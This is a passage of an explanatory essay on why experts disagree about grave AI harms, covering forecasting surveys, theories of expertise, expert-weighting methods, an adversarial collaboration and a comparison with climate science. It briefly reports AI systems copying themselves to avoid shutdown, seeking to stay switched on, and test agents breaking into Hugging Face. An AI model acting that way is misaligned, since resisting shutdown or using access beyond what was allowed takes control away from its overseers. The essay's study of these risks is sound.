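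Events since then support the company researchers at least on the speed of AI. In 2023 the combined forecast from Grace and colleagues gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem about three years later, in September 2026. Company researchers may have been right about speed for good reasons, but the interviews give no similar grounds for trusting them on what society will do with AI.

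The divide does not fit what O'Donovan and colleagues expected. They cite earlier sociological work suggesting that people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those one step away, and conclude that their own survey supports this. But they surveyed only AI researchers and compared them with the general public. Testing the idea would require data on people one step away, such as investors or officials. They also measured how widely researchers' opinions varied, not how unsure each researcher was.

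"Industry" covers several different groups. The people in industry who answered Field's survey were, if anything, less worried than the academics, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to think the public worries too much. Both surveys covered many kinds of company, while the interviews concentrated on the few that build the most advanced models. The four interviewees who had left those companies had mixed views on how clear the path was. They knew the work first-hand and probably had less reason to promote it, but four people are too few to separate the effect of experience from that of financial interest.

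### Theories of expertise

An engineer who trains language models, a political scientist who studies dictatorships and a superforecaster might disagree about the chance that AI will help a government stay in power for generations. Philosophers, sociologists and psychologists have each proposed ways to decide whom to believe.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how laypeople can choose between two experts when they cannot follow the technical arguments. He suggested looking at how well each expert answers the other's objections, how many other experts agree with each, what credentials each has, whether either has a stake in the answer, and how often each has been right before.

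On these tests, the engineer has excellent credentials in AI but none in politics, and may own shares in an AI company. The political scientist has credentials in politics and probably has less money at stake. The superforecaster may have no credentials in either subject, but has the best record of past predictions. Such records are especially useful to laypeople, because anyone can see whether an eclipse happened when an astronomer said it would. But superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within a year or so, and nobody can yet check a forecast about a government that lasts for generations.

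Goldman also warned against simply counting how many experts agree. If a hundred people would repeat whatever their teacher said, their agreement adds nothing to the teacher's opinion. The safety leaders do more than repeat others, but many of them read the same essays and talk to each other. If the errors in their 59 answers had a correlation of only 0.2, the average of those answers would be about as reliable as the average of five independent ones (59 ÷ (1 + 58 × 0.2) ≈ 4.7).

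Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, distinguished contributory from interactional expertise in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). People with contributory expertise can do a field's work, while those with interactional expertise can discuss it fluently but not do it, because they have spent enough time with people who do. Collins had studied gravitational-wave physicists for so long that, in a later test, a panel of them could not reliably tell his answers from a physicist's.

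The engineer has contributory expertise in AI but may know no more about dictatorships than a newspaper reader. The political scientist needs interactional expertise in AI to avoid assuming that surveillance in 2040 will be limited to what the chatbots of 2023 could do. The superforecaster has contributory expertise in forecasting but must learn enough about both subjects to use it, which takes much longer than filling in a survey. Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape AI.

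Collins and Evans argued that people without formal credentials can be experts. One of their main examples was Brian Wynne's research on sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from Chernobyl landed in 1986. The farmers knew the local land and how their sheep grazed, but government scientists largely ignored them and made avoidable mistakes. A detective who has spent ten years on bank fraud and now investigates cloned voices has comparable knowledge of AI crime, but none of the five entry rules was written with such a person in mind.

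The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition. Kahneman was known for studying its errors, and Klein for studying the skill of firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people develop real skill when their work contains regular patterns and they can learn these through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Experienced firefighters have had both, unlike stock pickers and long-range political forecasters, who may still feel confident in their judgments.

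Engineers learn within hours or days whether a change has improved a model, but they may never learn what a government did with that model. Political scientists can study many past dictatorships, but those dictatorships fell for different reasons, and none had today's AI. Superforecasters have years of practice making forecasts that are later scored, but only on short-range questions.

Forecasts of AI abilities may meet the condition about regular patterns better than forecasts of harm, since there is no steady long-run trend in, for example, deaths from AI-designed viruses. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, noted that political experts had forecast less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation, but it also pointed to steady long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy, and to similar trends in AI.

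One response is to ask each group only about the part it knows. Engineers might give a 50% chance that AI will enable amateurs to make a dangerous virus by 2030. Terrorism specialists might give a 20% chance that someone would then try, and epidemiologists a 5% chance that the attempt would kill a million people. Multiplying these invented figures gives 0.5%. But the errors multiply too, so if each figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the answer could be anywhere from about 0.06% to 4%. The specialists also need to have the same virus and the same amateurs in mind, so they still have to understand each other's subjects.

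### Interests, worry and unfamiliarity

Employees of AI companies have an interest in what people believe about AI, but it could bias them in either direction. They might play down its dangers to avoid regulation, or exaggerate its power to attract investors, which would also make it look more dangerous. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake in a technology. Following this advice strictly would exclude most of the people who have worked on the most advanced models. A better use of it is to give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests, such as an employee's warning about a product just before it goes on sale.

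Safety researchers have interests too, since their funding depends on others taking the danger seriously. A bigger problem is that many chose the field because they were already worried. Imagine 1,000 students, of whom 100 think the risk of an AI catastrophe is 30% and 900 think it is 1%. If 40% of the worried students and 2% of the others go into AI safety, the field will have 40 worried people and 18 unworried ones. The median estimate will be 30% in the field and 1% among the remaining students before anyone has learned anything more about the risk.

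Someone who chooses a field out of worry can still be right about it. People may become seismologists because earthquakes frighten them, and that is no reason to distrust them. But seismologists can check their estimates against a long record of earthquakes, and safety researchers have no such record of AI catastrophes. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. Thinking about the subject may have raised their estimates, or they may have thought about it more because their estimates were already high. Researchers could separate the two explanations by surveying students before they choose a field and again some years later.

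Other AI experts may be unworried because they have never studied the arguments. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. A third knew as little about the "AI alignment problem", the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

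Field suggests that this lack of knowledge affects how people judge the risk. It may well do so, but a vocabulary test cannot show which side is right, because people tend to learn the vocabulary of ideas they already find convincing. Astrologers know more about the houses of the zodiac than astronomers do, and this is no evidence for astrology. The comparison is unfair to safety researchers in one respect, because they have some ideas that other scientists can test in experiments on AI systems.

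The test also covered only part of the subject, since none of its four safety concepts has much to do with epidemics, fraud or dictatorship. An expert who had never heard of instrumental convergence might lack the background to judge the risk of AI systems escaping human control, but could still be excellent at judging how criminals will use them. The safety researchers knew some machine-learning concepts less well than the academics did.

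Many AI researchers have similar doubts about outsiders. When Grace and colleagues asked them how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The researchers may be right about how AI works, but a concern about how governments will use AI need not depend on technical details.

The people who run a study can also have interests. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, and the panel judged finance to be one of the most vulnerable sectors. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence data collection or analysis. Many panellists also co-authored the published paper, so they have some reason to want it to attract attention. They gave their ratings anonymously, which at least removed the temptation to impress colleagues.

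### Weighting experts by what they get right

*Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), by the mathematician Roger Cooke, sets out a way to weigh experts' opinions without judging the experts by their jobs, fame or motives. Experts first answer test questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. Those who do well on the test get more weight on the questions the organisers want answered. Researchers have used the method to estimate the danger from volcanoes and the future melting of ice sheets.

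For each test question, experts give a low, a middle and a high figure. They should expect the truth to fall below these figures 5%, 50% and 95% of the time, respectively. Cooke scores the experts on calibration, which depends on how closely their results match these percentages, and on information, which is higher when their ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

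The three experts below, and their information scores, are invented. Each expert answered ten test questions. The four counts show how many true answers fell into each range, from below the expert's low figure to above the high one.

| Expert | Counts | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of the weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 | 57% |
| Ben | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 2 | 0.63 | 43% |
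| Carl | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 3 | 0.005 | 0.4% |

To find the calibration score, Cooke measures the distance between the observed shares *s* and the expected shares *p* as *I* = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*). For Ana this is 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45), or about 0.044. Multiplying by twice the number of questions gives 0.89. Under the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly about 83% of the time, so Ana scores 0.83. Carl gave very narrow ranges, and six of the ten true answers fell outside them. A calibrated expert would almost never do this badly, so Carl's high information score barely helps.

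Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl now put the chance of an AI disaster that kills a million people at 2%, 5% and 40%. Their simple average is about 16%, but the weighted average is 3.4%. If Ana and Carl had swapped test results, the weighted average would be 25%. The weights therefore matter a lot when experts disagree as much as they do about AI.

The method works best when the test questions closely resemble the real ones. A volcanologist's knowledge of past eruptions probably helps predict the next one. For AI, organisers could ask about benchmark scores, cybercrime losses or the number of people who use chatbots, but answering these correctly may not help anyone predict a million deaths. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no relationship with beliefs about long-run risk, so weighting participants by accuracy might have changed little.

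Asking about several rare disasters would not help much either. One expert might give each of ten independent disasters a 1% chance, and another 5%. The chance that none of them happens is 90% if the first expert is right and 60% if the second is. If none happened, that would favour the first expert by odds of only three to two, although their estimates differ by a factor of five.

LEAP could still try a version of Cooke's method for its shorter-range forecasts. Murphy and colleagues already collect low, middle and high estimates for many quantities, though their low and high estimates are the 25th and 75th percentiles instead of the 5th and 95th. They would have to choose the test questions carefully, because questions about benchmarks would probably favour engineers, questions about fraud criminologists, and questions about coups political scientists. The organisers would have to decide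 which of these subjects is most like a harm that has never happened, and the experts might not agree on that.

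## Why experts disagree and whether they could agree

A different panel may give a different average answer, but the members of any panel will still disagree with one another. LEAP's groups of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts, but individuals differed widely. Murphy and colleagues quote one panellist who saw a wide consensus that AI was evolving rapidly and another who called the rapid scenario "unhinged".

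### Uncertainty and disagreement

Forecasts vary partly because each expert is unsure of the answer and partly because experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues separated the two on questions where panellists gave a low, a middle and a high estimate. Experts' own uncertainty made up 49% of the total variation, and disagreement between experts the other 51%.

To calculate this, the team turned each expert's three figures into a curve showing how likely the expert thought each possible answer was. They used a beta distribution for quantities with both an upper and a lower limit, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for those with only one limit, such as sums of money. They then combined the curves into one. By the law of total variance, the variance of the combined curve is the average of the experts' own variances plus the variance of their means.

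Suppose three experts forecast the share of work hours that AI will assist in 2030. Their means are 10%, 20% and 30%, and their standard deviations are 6, 8 and 10 points. The average of their variances, which measures their uncertainty, is (36 + 64 + 100) ÷ 3, or about 67. The variance of their means, which measures their disagreement, is (100 + 0 + 100) ÷ 3, also about 67. Uncertainty and disagreement therefore each account for half of the total variance.

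The median expert in LEAP gave a forecast of 18% on this question, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 9% to 30%. Disagreement between experts made up 35% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 and 47% for 2030. But in forecasts of the share of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs, disagreement fell from 59% of the variation for 2030 to 52% for 2040.

We can learn little about grave harms from the even split. The questions covered topics such as self-driving taxis and investment, and the fitted curves are least reliable in the tails, where disasters fall. The method also makes disagreement about rare events look small. If half of a group gives a disaster a 20% chance and the other half gives it 0.12%, their estimates differ by a factor of more than 160. But disagreement would account for only 11% of the variance, because even the worried half is very unsure whether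 the disaster will happen.

### Facts and values

In the Delphi study, experts differed most over how much probability to give to catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues consider disputes about who is vulnerable to AI largely empirical and disputes about responsibility largely normative. Researchers could study vulnerability by counting, for example, how many hospitals use AI and how often it fails. But whether companies that supply computing power should answer for the harm done by interacting AI agents depends on how much blame one assigns to distant causes.

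Disagreements about facts and values are harder to separate than this suggests, because the study defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. Only obligation is a matter of values. Whether a cloud company could detect a dangerous group of agents, for example, is a factual question. Experts gave one rating for all three, so we can't tell from the study how much they would still disagree if they agreed on the facts.

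Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve some disputes that their own method could not. In this kind of study, people with opposing views work together to find out exactly where they differ and what evidence would change their minds.

### Sceptics and worried experts in 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023. The institute recruited eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants, who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff of the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in effective altruism. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues published an article on the project in *Risk Analysis* in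 2025.

Participants read background material, debated online and by video call, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
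| AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being because of AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they stayed so far apart. The concerned group's median fell by five points, but many participants did not attribute their changes of mind to the debate.

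Adversarial collaborations on other subjects have had mixed results too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One participant said the studies had shown when each side's intuition was right. The AI groups could not run studies like these because they disagreed about events as far off as 2100.

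Researchers looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change the two groups' estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would make them more concerned. The concerned group would worry less if AI progressed for years without such a finding.

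Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute expected that resolving one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap. An invented example shows why a good crux can close so little of it. A worried expert puts the risk at 20% and thinks testers are as likely as not to find the dangerous abilities. She would raise her estimate to 30% if they did and lower it to 10% if they did not. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and thinks there is a 5% chance that testers will find the abilities. He would raise his estimate to 1% if they did and lower it to about 0.05% if they did not.

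The gap between the two experts' estimates is now 19.9 points. It would widen to 29 points if testers found the abilities and narrow to about 10 if they did not. The worried expert thinks the two results are equally likely and so expects an average gap of 19.5 points afterwards, while the sceptic expects 10.9 because he is almost sure that testers will not find the abilities. Measuring the gap in points hides how much the sceptic would change his mind, because a tenfold rise in his estimate would change the gap by less than one point.

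Some evidence of the kind the sceptics wanted has since appeared. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. This was a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour, though it differs from an AI system copying itself and resisting shutdown.

The groups differed on when AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were less important to the dispute. The difficulty of killing everyone matters much less for a disaster with survivors, so considering harms short of extinction removes one of the main disagreements.

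The groups were much closer on very bad outcomes over 1,000 years, which the sceptics put at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. These figures include extinction as well as grave non-existential harm. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly. If the sceptics' 30% were spread at a constant yearly rate, about 2.7% would fall before 2100, more than 20 times their estimate for existential catastrophe. Their actual forecasts may have put more of the risk in later centuries, but someone who dismisses extinction this century can still take other disasters seriously.

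One reader commented on the institute's summary that an argument that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably a bad one. The superforecasters' skepticism is some evidence against the concerned group, but they earned their records on short-range questions, where assuming slow change usually works. They would probably resist an argument that a sudden break with the past is coming, even if it were correct.

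Another highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. People on each side evidently treat their colleagues' views as evidence. This is reasonable, but it means that if a few prominent people changed their minds, many others could follow without any new facts about AI.

### What keeps experts apart

Without a base rate, an expert's starting point depends on which period of history they count. Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for estimating the chance of an event that has never happened. After *n* years without the event, the chance of at least one in the next *k* years is *k* ÷ (*n* + *k* + 1). No AI disaster has killed a million people. Counting from 1956, when a workshop founded the field, gives a chance of 10 ÷ 81, or 12%, over the next ten years. Counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022 gives 10 ÷ 15, or 67%. Neither estimate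 is very reliable, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between the two dates.

The two groups in the adversarial collaboration differed in the same way. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

Experts who start with different estimates can remain far apart even if they reason perfectly. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same prior beliefs cannot disagree once their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that it is doubtful whether people have identical priors in practice. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely if AI will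 cause a disaster as if it will not. If two experts respond to it correctly, one who put the chance of disaster at 0.1% will raise it to about 1%, and one who put it at 10% will raise it to about 53%.

Experts also disagree about how fast AI will advance, and they can draw opposite conclusions from the same past progress. One LEAP panellist thought that progress since ChatGPT's release did not justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years, while another called the past three years of progress immense and thought the next five could bring highly autonomous systems.

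But disagreement about the speed of AI progress explains only part of the disagreement about harm. Suppose two experts both accept LEAP's median forecasts of a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2050 if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 90%, and neither considers any speed in between, their overall estimates are 1.4% and 4.6%, which differ by a factor of about three. The gap between the sceptics and the concerned group was far larger, even though the two groups almost agreed that very powerful AI would arrive by 2100.

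Harms that build up slowly are hard to agree on even after they happen. There is much less room for argument about the cause of a sudden accident, such as an explosion at a chemical plant. If a democracy becomes authoritarian in 2038 after a recession, a border war and ten years of AI surveillance, historians will argue about which was to blame. Psychologists still dispute how much social media has damaged teenagers' mental health, despite well over a decade of data on millions of users.

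A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing computers that might misread the date. Few serious failures followed, and people still argue about whether the repairs worked or the danger was exaggerated. If governments respond to a forecast of AI-assisted epidemics by screening DNA orders and no epidemic follows, both the forecasters and their critics could claim to be right. The Delphi study asked for separate forecasts with and without safeguards, which makes the experts' claims clearer but no easier to check, because only one of the two futures will happen.

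People who agree on all of this can still disagree because their values differ. Suppose two experts accept that an AI surveillance system would prevent 10,000 murders over a decade and raise the chance of a lasting dictatorship by two percentage points. One may think the system is worth having, while the other thinks it is the most dangerous project in the country. More research on murder rates or dictatorships won't settle that dispute.

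### Should risk probabilities guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster could justify a probability with the record of similar events or with a well-tested theory, and astronomers have both for asteroid strikes. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, forecasters of AI extinction have neither, so their estimates are personal judgements presented as numbers. The two also argue that forecasters cannot prove their skill at predicting events that happen at most once.

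They also argue that when a democratic government restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the release of AI models for anyone to download, it owes them reasons they could reasonably accept, and that a stranger's guess of a 10% risk is not such a reason. They recommend policies that would help under a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones.

Their argument is strong for extinction and nearly as strong for a permanent world dictatorship, but weaker for harms with some history. Fraud losses have a long record, and epidemiologists know a good deal about how viruses spread, even if nobody knows how many people will try to make one. Narayanan does not reject all AI forecasting. He co-authored the LEAP paper with Murphy and colleagues, and most of its questions have answers that can be checked.

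The most practical reply is that every decision implies a probability. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. On costs alone, the rule is worthwhile if the yearly chance without it is above 2%. A government that rejects the rule on those grounds is acting as if the chance were lower, even if no one has estimated it.

Finding policies that work across a range of estimates also requires knowing the range. If experts' estimates of the yearly chance run from 0.1% to 5%, they will disagree about the rule above. But if a rule with the same effect cost only $20 million a year, it would be worthwhile at any chance above 0.04%, so all of them could support it. Knowing the probabilities would then help identify the kind of policy Narayanan and Kapoor want.

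Experts can also agree on how to describe a risk in words but disagree about its probability, which becomes clear when they give numbers. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of their senior colleagues, later asked them what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

But a single number can look more certain than it is. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a harm occurring. The brief uses two measures: belief, the share of the evidence that directly supports the prediction of harm, and plausibility, the share that does not count against it.

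For example, two experts might both say "20%". One has studied the subject closely and assigns 20% of the weight to evidence for the harm and 80% to evidence against it, so belief and plausibility are both 20%. The other assigns 5% for and 20% against, and leaves 75% uncommitted because so little is known. Her belief is 5% and her plausibility is 80%. A government should probably make a decision in the first case and pay for more research in the second. The method still depends on personal judgement about how to weigh the evidence, so it is a better response to the complaint about false precision than to the one about missing evidence.

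### When agreement is evidence

Experts may agree because they know something or because they share a mistake. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that we should trust a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He looks for three things: the experts mean the same thing by their terms and share basic assumptions, several different lines of evidence appear to support the conclusion, and the people who agree come from varied social backgrounds.

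The widely shared view that AI makes engineered epidemics more likely passes only part of this test. The experts who hold it are fairly varied, since they include both AI researchers and biosecurity specialists, though many in each group come from similar universities and countries. It is less clear that they mean the same thing, because some researchers asked about epidemics with at least 100,000 deaths and others only about "engineered viruses". The evidence is also mixed. AI matched top virologists on a written test, but in a laboratory trial novices with AI did no better than novices with only the internet.

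Miriam Solomon, another philosopher of science, doubts that consensus should be the goal. In *Social Empiricism* (2001), she argues that scientists should all adopt one theory only if it accounts for every success its rivals have had. Otherwise, dissent is useful because it keeps people working on ideas that may prove partly right. Elsewhere, she warns that group discussion can suppress what individual members know.

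By Solomon's standard, experts on AI harm should disagree at present. People who expected rapid progress have mostly been right about test scores and mathematics. Sceptics doubted that AI systems with high scores would quickly make beginners dangerous, and the laboratory trial showed they were closer to the truth. If everyone had been optimistic about AI's abilities, perhaps nobody would have thought the trial worth running.

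Her standard is harder to apply to policy. Scientists can pursue rival theories for decades without much harm to anyone else, but a government has to decide this year whether to require DNA screening. It can act without consensus, though it then needs to know how the experts are divided.

### The comparison with climate science

Campaigners often cite climate science as proof that experts can agree on a global danger. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses the research, gradually became more confident that humans were causing warming. In 1995 it found a "discernible human influence" on the climate. In 2001 it called human activity the likely main cause of recent warming. It raised "likely" to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. In 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal".

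Agreement on how strongly the climate responds took longer. A 1979 American report estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013, after 34 years of research, and narrowed its likely range to between 2.5 and 4°C only in 2021.

Economists still disagree widely about the damage from climate change. Using his 2016 model, William Nordhaus estimated that 3°C of warming would reduce world income by about 2%. Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel estimated in 2015 that unchecked warming, which would exceed 3°C, would leave average incomes in 2100 about 23% lower than they would otherwise be. Much of the difference depends on whether heat reduces output once or slows growth every year. Slowing growth by even 0.3 percentage points a year would leave incomes about 21% lower after 80 years.

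Forecasting grave harm from AI is more like estimating the damage from climate change than finding the cause of warming. Climate scientists looking for the cause had well-tested physics and more than a century of temperature records, and they were explaining something that had already begun. Experts on AI can likewise agree on facts about the present, such as what today's models can do and how criminals use them. But how much harm will follow depends on how people respond. The same is true of climate damage, which is the part of climate science where experts disagree most.

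The IPCC's history also shows how agreement can mislead. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues criticised the IPCC's projection that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out the possibility that ice sheets would start to flow faster into the sea, because the models of the time could not simulate it. The IPCC said so, but a planner who used only the published range would have built a sea wall that made no allowance for faster ice flow. In 2021 the IPCC wrote that it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high.

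Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that governments now needed a full account of the uncertainty more than they needed consensus. Experts who write joint reports on AI are also tempted to leave out what they cannot measure. Lasting dictatorship is harder to measure than fraud, so a report limited to well-supported findings will cover fraud in more detail, even though dictatorship could do far more harm.

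### Three views on whether to seek consensus

Some people expect consensus to form as evidence accumulates, as it did on the cause of global warming. This has already happened with some disputes about AI's abilities. In 2025, LEAP's panellists disagreed about whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and a year later AI had helped solve one.

Disputes about harm are likely to last longer. The best evidence that AI can cause a million deaths would be a disaster in which it did, and agreement would then come too late to prevent that disaster. Experts can learn from smaller accidents and near misses, but these won't necessarily lead them to agree. After a cyberattack that nearly cuts off a country's power, some may conclude that the danger is serious, while others conclude that the defences work.

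Others think experts can agree only on narrow questions, and cybercrime is their best example. LEAP's panellists can adjust their forecasts after comparing them with the FBI's yearly figure for reported losses, so their views could converge within a few years.

Even this agreement would cover less than it seems to. Many victims never report their losses, and the FBI's total doesn't show how much criminals would have stolen without AI. Two experts could also agree that reported losses will reach $46 billion in 2031 and still disagree about whether someone will use AI to shut down a power grid. If researchers concentrate on questions they can settle, governments may learn much more about the smaller harms than about the grave ones.

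A third group would stop aiming for consensus and instead record how far apart the estimates are, which assumptions separate them and what evidence would change them. Murphy and colleagues plan to search LEAP's data for "schools of thought", groups of people who give similar answers to many questions. The adversarial collaboration failed to bring its two groups together, but it did find that the sceptics are waiting for demonstrations of dangerous behaviour and that better economic forecasts would persuade hardly anyone.

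The main objection to mapping disagreement is that it gives governments and companies an excuse to do nothing. In 1969 a tobacco executive wrote that "doubt is our product", and the industry spent decades presenting a settled question as open. A map that gave every opinion equal space would help anyone who wanted to do the same with AI. The map needs to show clearly how many experts hold each view, what their reasons are, and where they already agree.

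Mapping is the most realistic of the three aims for grave harms over several decades, because the evidence that could justify a consensus does not yet exist. Mapping still allows experts to agree on cybercrime losses, or to reach wider agreement later, and it can show which evidence to collect. For example, the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues questioned would more than triple their median estimate of the outbreak risk if a repeat of the laboratory trial showed that AI greatly helped novices. A government deciding whether to spend more on preventing epidemics could therefore start by paying to repeat the trial.
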